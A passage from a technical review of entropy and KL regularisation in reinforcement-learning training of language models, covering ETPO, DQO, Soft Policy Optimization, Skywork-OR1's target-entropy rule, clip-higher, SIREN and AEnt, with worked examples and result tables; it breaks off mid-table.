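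ETPO replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for diverging from the original language model, ρ. Let w₁ to wₙ be the tokens of one action in state s. For every token except the last, the per-token soft Bellman update is

Q(s, w₁…wⱼ) ← E[ Q(s, w₁…wⱼ₊₁) ] − β KL(π‖ρ)

where the expectation and the divergence both refer to the next token. For the last token, the update adds the reward and discounts what follows:

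Q(s, w₁…wₙ) ← r(s, a) + γ( E[ Q(s′, w′₁) ] − β KL(π‖ρ) )

Here s′ is the next state and w′₁ is the first token of the next action.

This gives each token credit for how much it changes the expected outcome. Suppose two continuations of a line of code are equally likely, and one leads to a score of 0.9 and the other to 0.7. Ignoring the penalty, the text before them has a value of 0.8, so the first continuation gets a credit of +0.1 and the second gets −0.1. An action-level method would give every token in the line the same credit.

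Wen and colleagues prove that these updates agree with a soft update on the complete action. The proof relies on the divergence of a whole action being equal to the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. Discounting between tokens within an action would break this agreement. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 256-token action would keep about 8 percent of its value at the first token.

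The policy then moves towards

π(w) ∝ ρ(w) exp(Q(w)/β)

at each position. The factor ρ(w) offers some protection against bad Q-values. If the critic overestimates a junk token by 1, and the original model gave it a probability of one in ten million, the new policy gives it 0.2 percent when β is 0.1. When β is 0.05, the same error raises it to 98 percent.

In the experiments, CodeLlama-7B wrote machine-learning code for 14 small datasets. The reward was the resulting classifier's ROC AUC (a score between 0 and 1, where chance is 0.5), or −1 if the code failed to run. After a failure, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five attempts in total. The table shows the best score within 500 steps, averaged over the datasets.

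| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B without training | 0.7965 |
| GPT-4 without training | 0.7973 |
| PPO with a KL penalty, same credit for every token | 0.8005 |
| ETPO with discounting inside actions | 0.8015 |
| ETPO with one attempt per task | 0.8037 |
| ETPO | 0.8090 |

ETPO beat PPO on 13 of the 14 datasets and tied on the other, but the gains were small. One dataset, Balance Scale, accounted for more than a third of the average gain. PPO improved faster at first because it passes the reward to every token immediately, while ETPO passes it back token by token. ETPO later overtook PPO and was more stable.

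Training left the model's perplexity on ordinary text almost unchanged, for example 5.985 before and 5.987 after on Wikipedia articles. This is good evidence that ETPO didn't damage the language model, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevented damage, since there was no run without one. β was fixed, and Wen and colleagues don't report its value.

### What a target would mean with a reference model

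Replacing entropy with divergence from a reference model changes what a user would be asking for with a target. The divergence at one position is

KL(π‖ρ) = −H(π) − Σ π(w) ln ρ(w)

The first term rewards entropy as before. The second penalises probability on tokens that the reference considers unlikely. A target for this quantity is naturally an upper limit, D, and the dual update becomes

β ← β + λ(KL − D)

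β rises when the policy has moved too far from the reference, whereas α rises when the policy is too certain.

Suppose the reference gives 70 percent to one token and 29.99 percent to a sensible alternative, with the other 0.01 percent spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.61 | 0 |
| 95% top token, 5% alternative | 0.20 | 0.20 |
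| 98.85% top token, 1.15% junk | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100% top token | 0 | 0.36 |

The second and third policies both meet an entropy target of 0.2 nats, but only the second meets a KL limit of 0.3. Adding junk tokens to a policy that always chooses the top token raises its entropy but also its KL divergence, so it never helps meet the limit.

However, a KL limit does not guarantee any randomness. With a limit of 0.36 or more, the policy in this example could become deterministic. A policy that always picks the reference's top token has a divergence no greater than the reference's entropy. If D is at least the reference's average entropy over the texts the policy produces, the policy can therefore become deterministic at every token without violating the constraint.

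The limit can instead be interpreted in terms of how often the reference succeeds. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the closest policy that always solves it keeps the reference's correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the reference over the whole response is ln(1/p), which is 0.11 nats for a problem the reference solves 90 percent of the time and 2.3 nats for one it solves 10 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, 2.3 nats averages 0.0023 nats per token. The right limit therefore depends on how hard the prompts are and how much improvement the user wants. Adding unused tokens to the vocabulary doesn't change it.

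Can a user keep an entropy target and still benefit from the reference? Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, show that a KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward of β ln ρ(w) for each token. One could fix the weight of the extra reward at β and let the dual update adjust a separate entropy weight, α. The best policy would then be

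π(w) ∝ ρ(w)^(β/α) exp(Q(w)/α)

When α equals β, this is the ordinary KL solution. When α exceeds β, it flattens the reference, much as a higher sampling temperature would. In the example above, if all tokens have equal Q-values, raising α to 1.25β increases the junk probability from 0.01 percent to 0.6 percent, and raising α to 2β increases it to 74 percent. If the policy can't meet its entropy target with good alternatives, automatic tuning would therefore raise α and bring the vocabulary problem back, despite the reference.

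### The language model as its own critic

Ji and colleagues also found a way to avoid a separate Q-network. Since the optimal policy determines how the Q-values of different tokens compare, they define

Q(s, w) = V(s) + β ln π(w|s)

and train only the language model and a second network for V, which outputs one value per position. Every token then has a Q-value from the start, based on the model's pretrained probabilities. Their method, DQO, learns from a fixed set of responses written in advance.

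On a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DQO raised accuracy on MATH from 58.6 to 74.2 percent. The best alternative, fine-tuning on only the correct responses, reached 71.4 percent. DQO worked best when trained on the final outcome. Putting more weight on estimates about 20 tokens ahead lowered the accuracy of Gemma, another seven-billion-parameter model, by 4.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replayed responses also needed importance weights, which adjust for how likely the current policy is to write them, and removing these from the policy's loss lowered accuracy on GSM8K by at least 3.8 points. Ji and colleagues chose a β of 0.03 from five values between 0.01 and 1.

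Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also removed the value network in *Soft Policy Optimization*. They estimate each prompt's value once, before training, by sampling from the reference policy. The value of a partial response is that estimate plus β times the sum of ln(π/ρ) over its tokens. These values are consistent from one token to the next by construction, so training only has to reduce the gap between the final value and the reward.

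For example, take β = 0.1, a reward of 0 for success and −1 for failure, and a prompt that the reference solves 10 percent of the time. The prompt's soft value is −0.23. To bring the final value of a correct response up to 0, training has to make that response ten times as likely as under the reference. A wrong response has to become about 2,200 times less likely. Because the loss applies to the whole response, training doesn't have to pass the reward back through a chain of separate estimates.

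On competitive programming problems, the method beat PPO at producing at least one correct program in ten attempts, trained about 85 percent faster, and could learn from old samples. These results make it the strongest case for using soft values and off-policy training with language models, although "soft" again means staying close to a reference.

Automatic tuning would be awkward in both methods. Their values contain β times a log-probability, so halving β would halve that part of every value even if the model did not change. Cohen and colleagues' prompt estimates also depend on β. Asad and colleagues found that an adjustable α harmed discrete soft actor-critic when the critic's targets depended on it, and the values in these two methods depend on β even more directly.

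Replay can also change how much randomness a policy needs. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an entropy coefficient of 0.01, common in training on fresh samples, made policies too random when combined with a replay buffer. The paper attributes this to the variety that old samples already provide, and its final configuration has no entropy bonus. This suggests that a coefficient or entropy target chosen for fresh samples may not suit replay. The coefficient was constant, so the result isn't evidence against a tuning rule that would have lowered it.

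### Maximum entropy without a reference model

Removing the reference model would simplify the algorithm and save memory. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Such a model only approximates those preferences, so a policy can learn to score well on it while writing worse text, which is called overoptimisation.

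The experiments used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts. RLOO has no critic and compares each response with the others for the same prompt. One version subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, and the other added an entropy bonus divided by the response's length. A grid search determined the entropy coefficients, and GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

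With the smaller model, every entropy coefficient led to overoptimisation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, although the KL version worked well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the entropy version won about half of the comparisons, close to the 50 to 55 percent of good KL runs and well above the 30 to 35 percent before reinforcement learning. But a run with the coefficient set to 0 also won about half, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate, not the entropy bonus.

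The larger model did worse. None of its entropy runs beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the KL version still succeeded at a rate 20 times higher. Çağatan and Akgün also tried limiting the size of each update by reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001, but the model still overoptimised.

Entropy fell or stayed stable in the successful runs and rose in the failed ones. This correlation alone can't show that entropy caused the failures, since a policy that drifts into strange text may become less certain as a result. Reversing the experiment to penalise entropy gave better evidence, because the smaller model then no longer overoptimised at 10⁻⁶. With the larger model, the same penalty either stopped learning or failed to prevent overoptimisation, so reducing entropy isn't a dependable remedy.

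In successful runs with the KL penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference rose at first and then grew very slowly, while in the entropy runs it kept growing almost linearly. The penalty's weight needed careful tuning, since it was the only difference between a successful KL run and an overoptimised one. Under the entropy bonus, the two model sizes ended with almost the same divergence but only the larger one collapsed, so divergence alone didn't determine the outcome.

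These experiments had no critic, replay buffer or target entropy, so they test only the maximum-entropy objective, not the whole soft actor-critic algorithm. Automatic tuning would probably not have fixed the problem. The dual update would have lowered α as entropy rose above its target, but α cannot go below zero, and at zero nothing would keep the policy near sensible text. The same failure may not occur in training for reasoning, because a mathematics checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

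### Which methods adjust the weight automatically

The methods differ in what counts as an action and what the weighted term rewards.

| Method | Unit of choice | Source of values | Weighted term | How the weight is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-GLAM | Listed action | Q-network | Entropy | Automatically, with a target of 0 or 0.01 nats |
| ETPO | Token | Q-network | KL from the original model | Constant |
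| DQO | Token | Language model and value network | KL from the reference | Constant, from a grid |
| Soft Policy Optimization | Token | Language model and prompt estimates | KL from the reference | Constant |
| Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs | Whole response | None | Entropy per token | Constant, from a grid |

Only SAC-GLAM tunes α automatically, and its entropy targets are so low that the tuning rule does little except reduce α. None of the token-level methods adjusts its entropy weight, and S3AC, the most recent token-level critic, has no entropy term in its values.

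The full algorithm is practical when the environment supplies a short list of actions, and replay can then be worth its overhead. For free text, it is better to decide separately whether to use a critic and whether to use the temperature rule. A user could combine the rule with a critic like S3AC's and leave entropy out of the values, as Asad and colleagues recommend for games, or add the rule to a method with no critic.

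## Adding only the target-entropy rule to reasoning-model training

Skywork-OR1 is a family of three reasoning models that Skywork AI released in 2025. Their training method adds an entropy term to GRPO and adjusts the term's weight to move the policy's entropy towards a target. It uses no critic and does not include entropy in the advantages. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes the rule and the experiments that led to it.

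Skywork started with the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which already produce long chains of reasoning, and trained them further on mathematics and programming problems.

### The rule and how it differs from the dual update

The rule stores a coefficient c, which starts at 0. Each training step begins with a new batch of responses, from which the software estimates the policy's average token entropy, e. The step then goes as follows:

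1. If e is at or below the target of 0.2 nats, set the entropy weight α to c. Otherwise set α to 0.
2. Update the policy with this α.
3. If e is below 0.2, raise c by 0.005. If e is above 0.2, lower c by 0.005.

The coefficient c is therefore 0.005 times the number of steps spent below the target minus the number spent above it.

| | Soft actor-critic | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a change | Depends on the gap, or is roughly a fixed percentage with Adam and log α | Always 0.005 |
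| Entropy above the target | α shrinks gradually but still applies | The entropy term switches off at once |
| Starting weight | Often 1 | 0 |
| Entropy in the values | Yes, through the critic | No |
| Where entropy comes from | States in a replay buffer | Responses the policy has just written |

Skywork's fixed step lets its rule change α much faster than soft actor-critic's rule does. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0003, soft actor-critic could at most double α in the 2,160 steps that produced Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Skywork's rule can raise α from 0 to 0.05 in ten steps.

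The one-sided gate matters even more. When the weight starts at 0, the smallest positive value the rule can apply is 0.005. One of Skywork's experiments held the weight constant at that value and ended in entropy explosion. The rule can use such a weight because it removes the entropy term at the first measurement above 0.2 and restores it when entropy falls back.

Like PPO's entropy bonus, Skywork's doesn't reward the policy for reaching positions with many good options. Omitting that reward may do little harm, because in Asad and colleagues' Atari experiments, automatic tuning worked well only when they left entropy out of the critic.

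Skywork's training also drops every group of responses whose advantages are all zero, since only the entropy term would have a gradient there. It uses no KL penalty. In a test during the second training stage, a penalty with a weight of 0.001 pulled the policy back towards the reference model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. Without the penalty, only the rewards and the clipping keep the entropy term from spreading probability over junk tokens.

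### Ten steps by hand

The table applies the rule to ten invented entropy values in turn. The first pair of columns uses the report's formula unchanged, and the second also keeps c from going below 0. The two versions would produce different entropies in real training, but using the same values for both makes them easier to compare.

| Step | Entropy | c as printed | α as printed | c with a floor | α with a floor |
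|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21 | −0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

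As printed, the rule pushes entropy down at steps 3 and 4, when it should push it up. Entropy was above the target for the first two steps, so c became negative, and a negative α penalises entropy even when it is too low. Two steps of this do little harm, but if a policy's entropy stayed above the 0.2 target for its first 50 steps, c would be −0.25 by the time entropy reached the target. The rule would then push entropy down for 50 more steps before c returned to zero.

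The formula has no floor, although *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* states beside its loss function that α is never negative. The entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B also generally stays at or above 0.2, which would be surprising if c had first built up a large negative value. The researchers therefore seem to have intended a floor. Anyone reimplementing the rule should add one, and anyone using the released code should check for one first.

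A floor does not prevent build-up in the other direction. In the last two columns, α is largest at step 7, when entropy is almost back at the target. After 100 consecutive steps below the target, c would be 0.5, a hundred times its first positive value. The gate would remove the term once entropy rose above 0.2, but a single update with such a large weight could push entropy far above that level.

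### Why Skywork gave up constant weights

Skywork's researchers first tried constant weights on the entropy term. In a preliminary pair of runs, a weight of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and led to higher test scores. They later tried weights of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, continuing from the end of its first training stage. At 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. At the other four, including the 0.005 that had worked better in the preliminary runs, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner with larger weights.

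The training data also affected entropy. Two runs used the same settings, including a constant weight of 0.001, but different sets of mathematics problems. Entropy declined steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

A workable constant may exist for that model between 0.0001 and 0.0005, a range these experiments did not test. But the reversal between datasets suggests that a user would have to search again whenever the problems changed. For another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that 0.001 lessened the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously in the later stages.

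A constant weight can also stop working partway through a run, so a short trial run can miss the problem. In one of Shen's experiments, the weight kept entropy stable at first, but after step 200 entropy fluctuated drastically and performance levelled off.

### Several gradient steps on each batch

In most of Skywork's experiments on entropy collapse, a batch contains 64 prompts with 16 responses each. On-policy training takes one gradient step on all 1,024 responses. A common alternative splits the batch into two or four parts and takes a step on each. The first step changes the policy, so the remaining responses are off-policy.

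Taking extra gradient steps per batch added almost no time, because generating the responses took about three quarters of the total. A thousand training steps took 116 hours with one gradient step per batch and 118 hours with four. But with two or four gradient steps, entropy soon fell very low and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one, entropy declined gradually, and scores rose more slowly but ended higher.

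Skywork's researchers tested whether the smaller parts caused the collapse, since gradients from fewer responses are noisier. Runs that took a single step on batches of 16 or 32 prompts did not collapse early, which suggests that the off-policy data was the cause. Enlarging the batch to 256 prompts while still taking four steps did not prevent the collapse.

They then added the entropy rule to the version with four steps. The rule prevented the collapse and raised test scores, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the entropy term, which covers the entire vocabulary, raises the probability of many unintended tokens. They advise against using the rule when each batch gets many gradient steps, but found entropy acceptably stable with one or two steps.

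Vocabulary size is the same with one gradient step as with four, so it can't be the whole explanation. The rule also measures entropy and changes c only once per batch, which probably contributes. With four gradient steps, the policy can move further before the next measurement, so the same weight has more time to push entropy past the target. Repeating the test with an entropy term limited to likely tokens would help separate the two causes.

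The experiment with four steps is Skywork's only direct comparison of training with and without the rule, and Skywork reports the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. It is harder to tell how much the rule contributed to the released models. The next table compares Skywork-OR1-7B, trained on-policy with the rule, with the on-policy baseline from the experiments, which had no entropy control. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

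| Model | Training steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 55.5 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| On-policy baseline without the rule | 2,700 | 69.2 | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B with the rule | 1,320 | 70.2 | 54.6 | 47.6 |

The two trained models also differ in batch size, response length and number of steps, so the table can't isolate the rule's effect, but it does show that on-policy GRPO can achieve nearly the same scores without the rule. The case for the rule is stronger when off-policy data is hard to avoid, as in asynchronous systems, which keep generating responses while the policy is being updated. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, for example, was trained with two gradient steps per batch, and the researchers credit the rule with containing the collapse.

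### Raising the upper clipping limit instead

Clip-higher, from the GRPO variant DAPO, preserves entropy without an entropy term by raising the upper clipping limit above the usual 1.2. A token whose old probability is above 83 percent can never reach 1.2 times that probability, so the limit restricts only less likely tokens. Raising it lets their probabilities increase more with each batch.

Skywork's researchers tested clip-higher on the same version with four gradient steps. They left the lower limit at 0.8 and raised the upper one:

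| Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Entropy collapsed quickly and test scores were poor |
| 1.25 and 1.265 | Entropy fell more slowly and test scores improved |
| 1.28 | Entropy rose sharply and test scores did not improve |

The limit that failed, 1.28, is the one DAPO recommends. A helpful limit and a harmful one differed by only 0.015, so clip-higher can need as much tuning as a constant entropy weight, and it has no feedback to correct a poor choice. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) addresses this by changing the clipping limits during training, for example to raise entropy first and lower it later.

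Clip-higher doesn't act directly on tokens that the model hasn't sampled, but it needs less memory than an exact entropy bonus. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an exact bonus requires holding the logits for the whole vocabulary in memory. For one response of 32,768 tokens from a Qwen model, that is about 5 billion values, or 10 gigabytes at two bytes each, unless the response is processed in pieces.

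Clip-higher has no effect in strictly on-policy training, because the old and new policies are identical when the single gradient step begins, so every ratio is 1 and no token is clipped. It can help only with two or more gradient steps per batch, whereas Skywork recommends its target-entropy rule for one or two.

### Sampling temperature still matters

Skywork's researchers also compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 during training. Both runs used the entropy rule with a target of 0.2. They used an early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and only mathematics problems. To keep the comparison fair, they tested both models at a temperature of 0.6.

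The run with a sampling temperature of 0.6 began with lower entropy and learned more slowly. A temperature of 1.0 can lower accuracy in the first steps, but it led to larger gains, and all the released models were trained with it. The researchers attribute the slower learning at 0.6 to similar responses, which concentrate the updates on a narrow set of tokens even when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

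The rule kept entropy around 0.2 in this experiment, so holding average entropy at a target does not replace choosing a suitable sampling temperature. A user who samples at another temperature also has to decide whether to measure entropy before or after dividing the logits by that temperature. If a position has two possible tokens with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, its entropy is 0.50 nats before the logits are divided by 0.6 and 0.30 nats afterwards. Meeting the same target would therefore require a more random model if entropy is measured after the division.

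### An independent test

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested Skywork's rule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no earlier training on long chains of reasoning. Training used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and at most 4,096 tokens per response. Each batch of 256 prompts got four gradient steps, more than Skywork recommends for the rule.

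The study used a target entropy of 0.2, taken from Skywork, and another of 0.3657, the model's entropy before training, measured on its responses to 1,000 training prompts. With the higher target, entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. The initial fall is expected because the coefficient starts at 0.

In the table, accuracy is the average over 64 responses to each problem. The fourth column counts the problems with at least one correct response among the 64. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the last column is the average of LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, which tests instruction following.

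| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics, solved at least once | Coding and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four gradient steps | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 | 21.10 |
| With the rule, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05 | 72.12 | 19.21 |
| With the rule, target 0.3657 | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 | 17.98 |
| With clip-higher, limit 1.28 | 0.539 | 43.96 | 73.80 | 18.62 |
| GRPO, one gradient step | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 | 19.01 |

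The rule held entropy almost exactly at the target of 0.2 but lowered average accuracy by two points. The higher target raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Both targets increased the share of problems solved at least once, which fits the study's finding that higher entropy goes with more varied responses. Plain GRPO with one gradient step increased that share even more.

The effect differed widely between the benchmarks in these averages. With the higher target, accuracy rose from 31.4 to 34.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 14.9 to 18.7 percent on AIME 2025. On AMC 2023, another American competition, it fell from 75.4 to 68.5 percent, which cancelled most of the gain. The AIME 2025 result deserves less weight because the study used that benchmark to choose which checkpoint to test.

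Accuracy fell most on programming. On LiveCodeBench, it dropped from 12.4 percent without the rule to 7.2 percent with a target of 0.2 and 6.3 percent with a target of 0.3657. Across the study's training runs, higher entropy was associated with lower LiveCodeBench accuracy (rank correlation −0.89). These models trained only on mathematics, so the result may not apply to Skywork's mixture of mathematics and code. Still, a user who tunes the target on one kind of problem should test the model on others.

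The study reports one score per setting and doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or less could be chance. The AIME 2024 curves still support its conclusion that a model can become more accurate without becoming less random, since accuracy kept improving while entropy stayed near its starting value.

### The evidence for a target of 0.2

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* uses a target of 0.2 in every experiment with the rule, including those on data, response length and sampling temperature. The released models show that good results are possible with this target, but without comparisons to other targets, they can't show that it is better than 0.1 or 0.4.

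The independent test compared two targets. The target of 0.3657 did better on mathematics, by 2.3 points in accuracy and 1.6 points in problems solved at least once, but worse on programming. This is weak support for basing the target on the model's initial entropy, because the test covered only one model and two target values.

Results from the same study's own method suggest that how entropy is controlled matters as much as the target. The method changes how strongly the policy learns from tokens in better-than-average responses, because increasing those tokens' probabilities is the main cause of entropy collapse. It lowers their weight by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2, keeping the weight between 0 and 1. Final entropy was similar to that with Skywork's rule (0.187 versus 0.197), but mathematics accuracy was higher (45.66 versus 43.05). The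 0.2 target alone therefore doesn't explain the rule's poor score. The entropy bonus itself may have reduced accuracy, which would be consistent with Skywork's suspicion about unintended tokens.

Low entropy doesn't always lead to poor accuracy. The second-highest mathematics score in the study, 45.54, came from a method that ended with an entropy of 0.017.

The number of gradient steps per batch can matter more than entropy control. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, the study's method kept entropy near 0.2 with four gradient steps per batch and averaged 21.6 on mathematics, compared with 21.4 for plain GRPO. Plain GRPO with one step averaged 26.0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no such advantage from using one step, so the best number of steps remains unsettled, but trying fewer is an easy first test before adding an entropy rule.

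*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a fixed entropy target. In its experiments on training with few examples, a plain entropy bonus often caused entropy explosion. Other methods kept entropy moderate but scored well below the paper's own method, which makes entropy on the target problems follow the pattern seen on general-domain data. The paper concludes that how entropy changes over time matters as well as its level. The comparison can't prove this, because the methods differ in more than their entropy curves.

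### Changes in later rules

Later work keeps the idea of an adjustable weight but changes parts of the rule. Shen replaces the single target with a band. Writing λ for the entropy weight, H for the measured entropy and β for the step size, the update is

λ ← λ + β · max(H_low − H, 0) − β · max(H − H_high, 0)

and the program then confines λ to fixed lower and upper limits. Inside the band, the weight stays the same. Outside it, the change grows with the distance, so a small deviation causes only a small correction. With a lower limit of zero or more, the weight can't become negative, and the upper limit stops it from building up during a long spell of low entropy. Shen's H covers only the more likely tokens. The cost is more settings, since the user has to choose two entropy values and two limits for the weight in place of one target.

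*EntroPIC* (2025) argues that earlier methods slow the fall in entropy but can't easily hold it near a target without hurting performance. It uses a controller from engineering instead. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* combines an adaptive controller with an estimate of the entropy gradient that doesn't need the full set of logits.

*PAEC* (2026) groups Skywork's rule with Adaptive Entropy Regularization, which sets the entropy weight by problem difficulty and bases the target on the model's initial entropy. *PAEC* addresses where in a long response to allow entropy, which a single weight for every token can't control.

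## Choosing which tokens and positions count towards the entropy

An ordinary entropy bonus covers the whole vocabulary at every position of a response. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* examines a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model ruined by such a bonus. Entropy exploded at step 40 of training with an entropy weight of 0.005, but not with a weight of 0.001. The paper then compares the outputs of the original model and the step-40 model on the same AIME 2024 problem.

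The original model put nearly all the probability of its first token on a few sensible words. By step 40, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Entropy in the original model's response was high at only a few positions, often at forking tokens such as "To", "Once" and "Then". The step-40 model's response made no sense and had high entropy almost everywhere. The researchers suspect that one uncertain token makes the model less certain about the next, and that this uncertainty builds through the response.

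The training settings may have contributed to the explosion, so a weight of 0.005 is not a general threshold for it. Each batch got 16 gradient steps, four times as many as in the test where Skywork's rule left entropy unstable. The upper clipping limit was 1.28, and there was no KL penalty.

### Restricting the tokens, the positions and the size of the bonus

The researchers' remedy, SIREN, adds an entropy term to Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. It works as follows:

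1. At each position, find the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Rescale those probabilities to add up to 1 and compute their entropy, H′.
2. In each response, keep only the positions where H′ is above a chosen quantile.
3. Average H′ over the kept positions in the batch to get H̄.
4. Subtract β(H̄ − H_a)² from the training objective, where H_a is the value of H̄ at the first training step.

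The paper gives neither p nor the quantile, so anyone reproducing SIREN from the text has to choose both.

The squared penalty in step 4 behaves like an entropy bonus with weight 2β(H_a − H̄). With β at 0.005, as in the main experiment, the weight is 0.001 when H̄ is 0.1 nats below its starting value and 0.005 when it is 0.5 nats below. Above the starting value, the weight is negative, so the term pushes entropy down.

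Unlike Skywork's coefficient, SIREN's weight depends only on the current gap and doesn't accumulate. Because the penalty is part of the loss, the software recomputes the gap at every gradient step rather than once per batch. But if the rewards keep pushing entropy down, some gap has to remain for the penalty to balance them. With β at 0.001, the penalty was too weak to control entropy. With β at 0.005, entropy rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, then fell and levelled off higher than in the runs with Dr.GRPO alone and with an ordinary bonus of 0.001.

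### SIREN's scores and ablations

The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The majority-vote score counts a problem as solved if the most common answer among 8 or 32 responses is correct.

| Method | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.9 | 21.3 |
| Dr.GRPO without an entropy term | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus, weight 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
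| Entropy term added to the advantages | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Policy updates only at high-entropy positions | 49.8 | 43.3 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |

Like SIREN, two other methods in the table favour high-entropy positions, but both had lower average accuracy than plain Dr.GRPO, so selecting positions isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

SIREN's 5.4-point majority-vote lead over the ordinary entropy bonus is less secure than it looks, because 3.3 of those points came from five AIME problems. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The researchers also used accuracy on the same benchmarks to choose which checkpoint to test. SIREN's lead in average accuracy is smaller, at 1.6 points, but that measure uses every response.

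SIREN also had higher average accuracy than the ordinary bonus on two other models, with 37.0 against 35.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 8.7 against 6.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. All the tests were on mathematics.

Removing parts of SIREN from the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run gave these results:

| Version | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| Without the nucleus | 49.2 | 43.1 |
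| Without the selection of positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Squared penalty only | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| Nucleus and selected positions, without the squared penalty | 44.3 | 30.6 |

The squared penalty did the most to keep training stable. The model trained normally even when the penalty covered the whole vocabulary at every position (fourth row). An ordinary bonus on the selected tokens and positions (last row) drove entropy far too high at a weight of only 0.0001, although the same kind of bonus over the whole vocabulary had been stable at 0.001.

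One possible reason is that step 3 averages over fewer positions. If a fifth of the positions remain, each one counts five times as much as it would in an average over the whole response. Restricting the bonus can therefore make it stronger at the remaining positions.

Adding either of the two restrictions alone to the squared penalty lowered the majority-vote score by about three points, while adding both raised it by 2.3. Each version has only one score, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is due to chance.

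### Clamped entropy

Shen restricts the tokens but not the positions. The method, AEnt, ranks the vocabulary by probability at each position, drops the lowest-ranked share p, rescales the rest and computes their entropy:

H̃(s) = −Σ π̃(a|s) ln π̃(a|s), summed over the tokens that remain

Shen calls this the clamped entropy. The paper's description of the cut-off could mean a share of the probability or a share of the tokens, but the code in Ant Group's *AEnt* counts tokens. With p at 0.33, it drops about a third of the 151,643 tokens in a Qwen vocabulary and keeps about 101,600. The maximum entropy falls only from 11.93 to 11.53 nats, which would lower the bias term in Shen's bound from 73 to 71.

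Shen's synthetic test with 100,000 actions used far stricter clamps, which kept 2,000 actions when 10 or 15 were optimal, 1,500 when 5 were, and 300 when only one was. The clamp's success in that test is therefore weak evidence of how well a clamp that keeps two thirds of a vocabulary would work.

How the clamp helped there is also unclear. When there was only one optimal action, its starting logit would have placed it in the top 300 in only about 4 percent of runs. In the other runs, the clamped bonus could not have raised its logit at first. The bonus probably helped by slowing the policy's convergence on worse actions until it sampled the optimal one.

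AEnt combines the clamp with the band rule, which adjusts the weight in proportion to how far clamped entropy lies outside an allowed range. Shen trained three models and compared AEnt with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus of constant weight. The scores are percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
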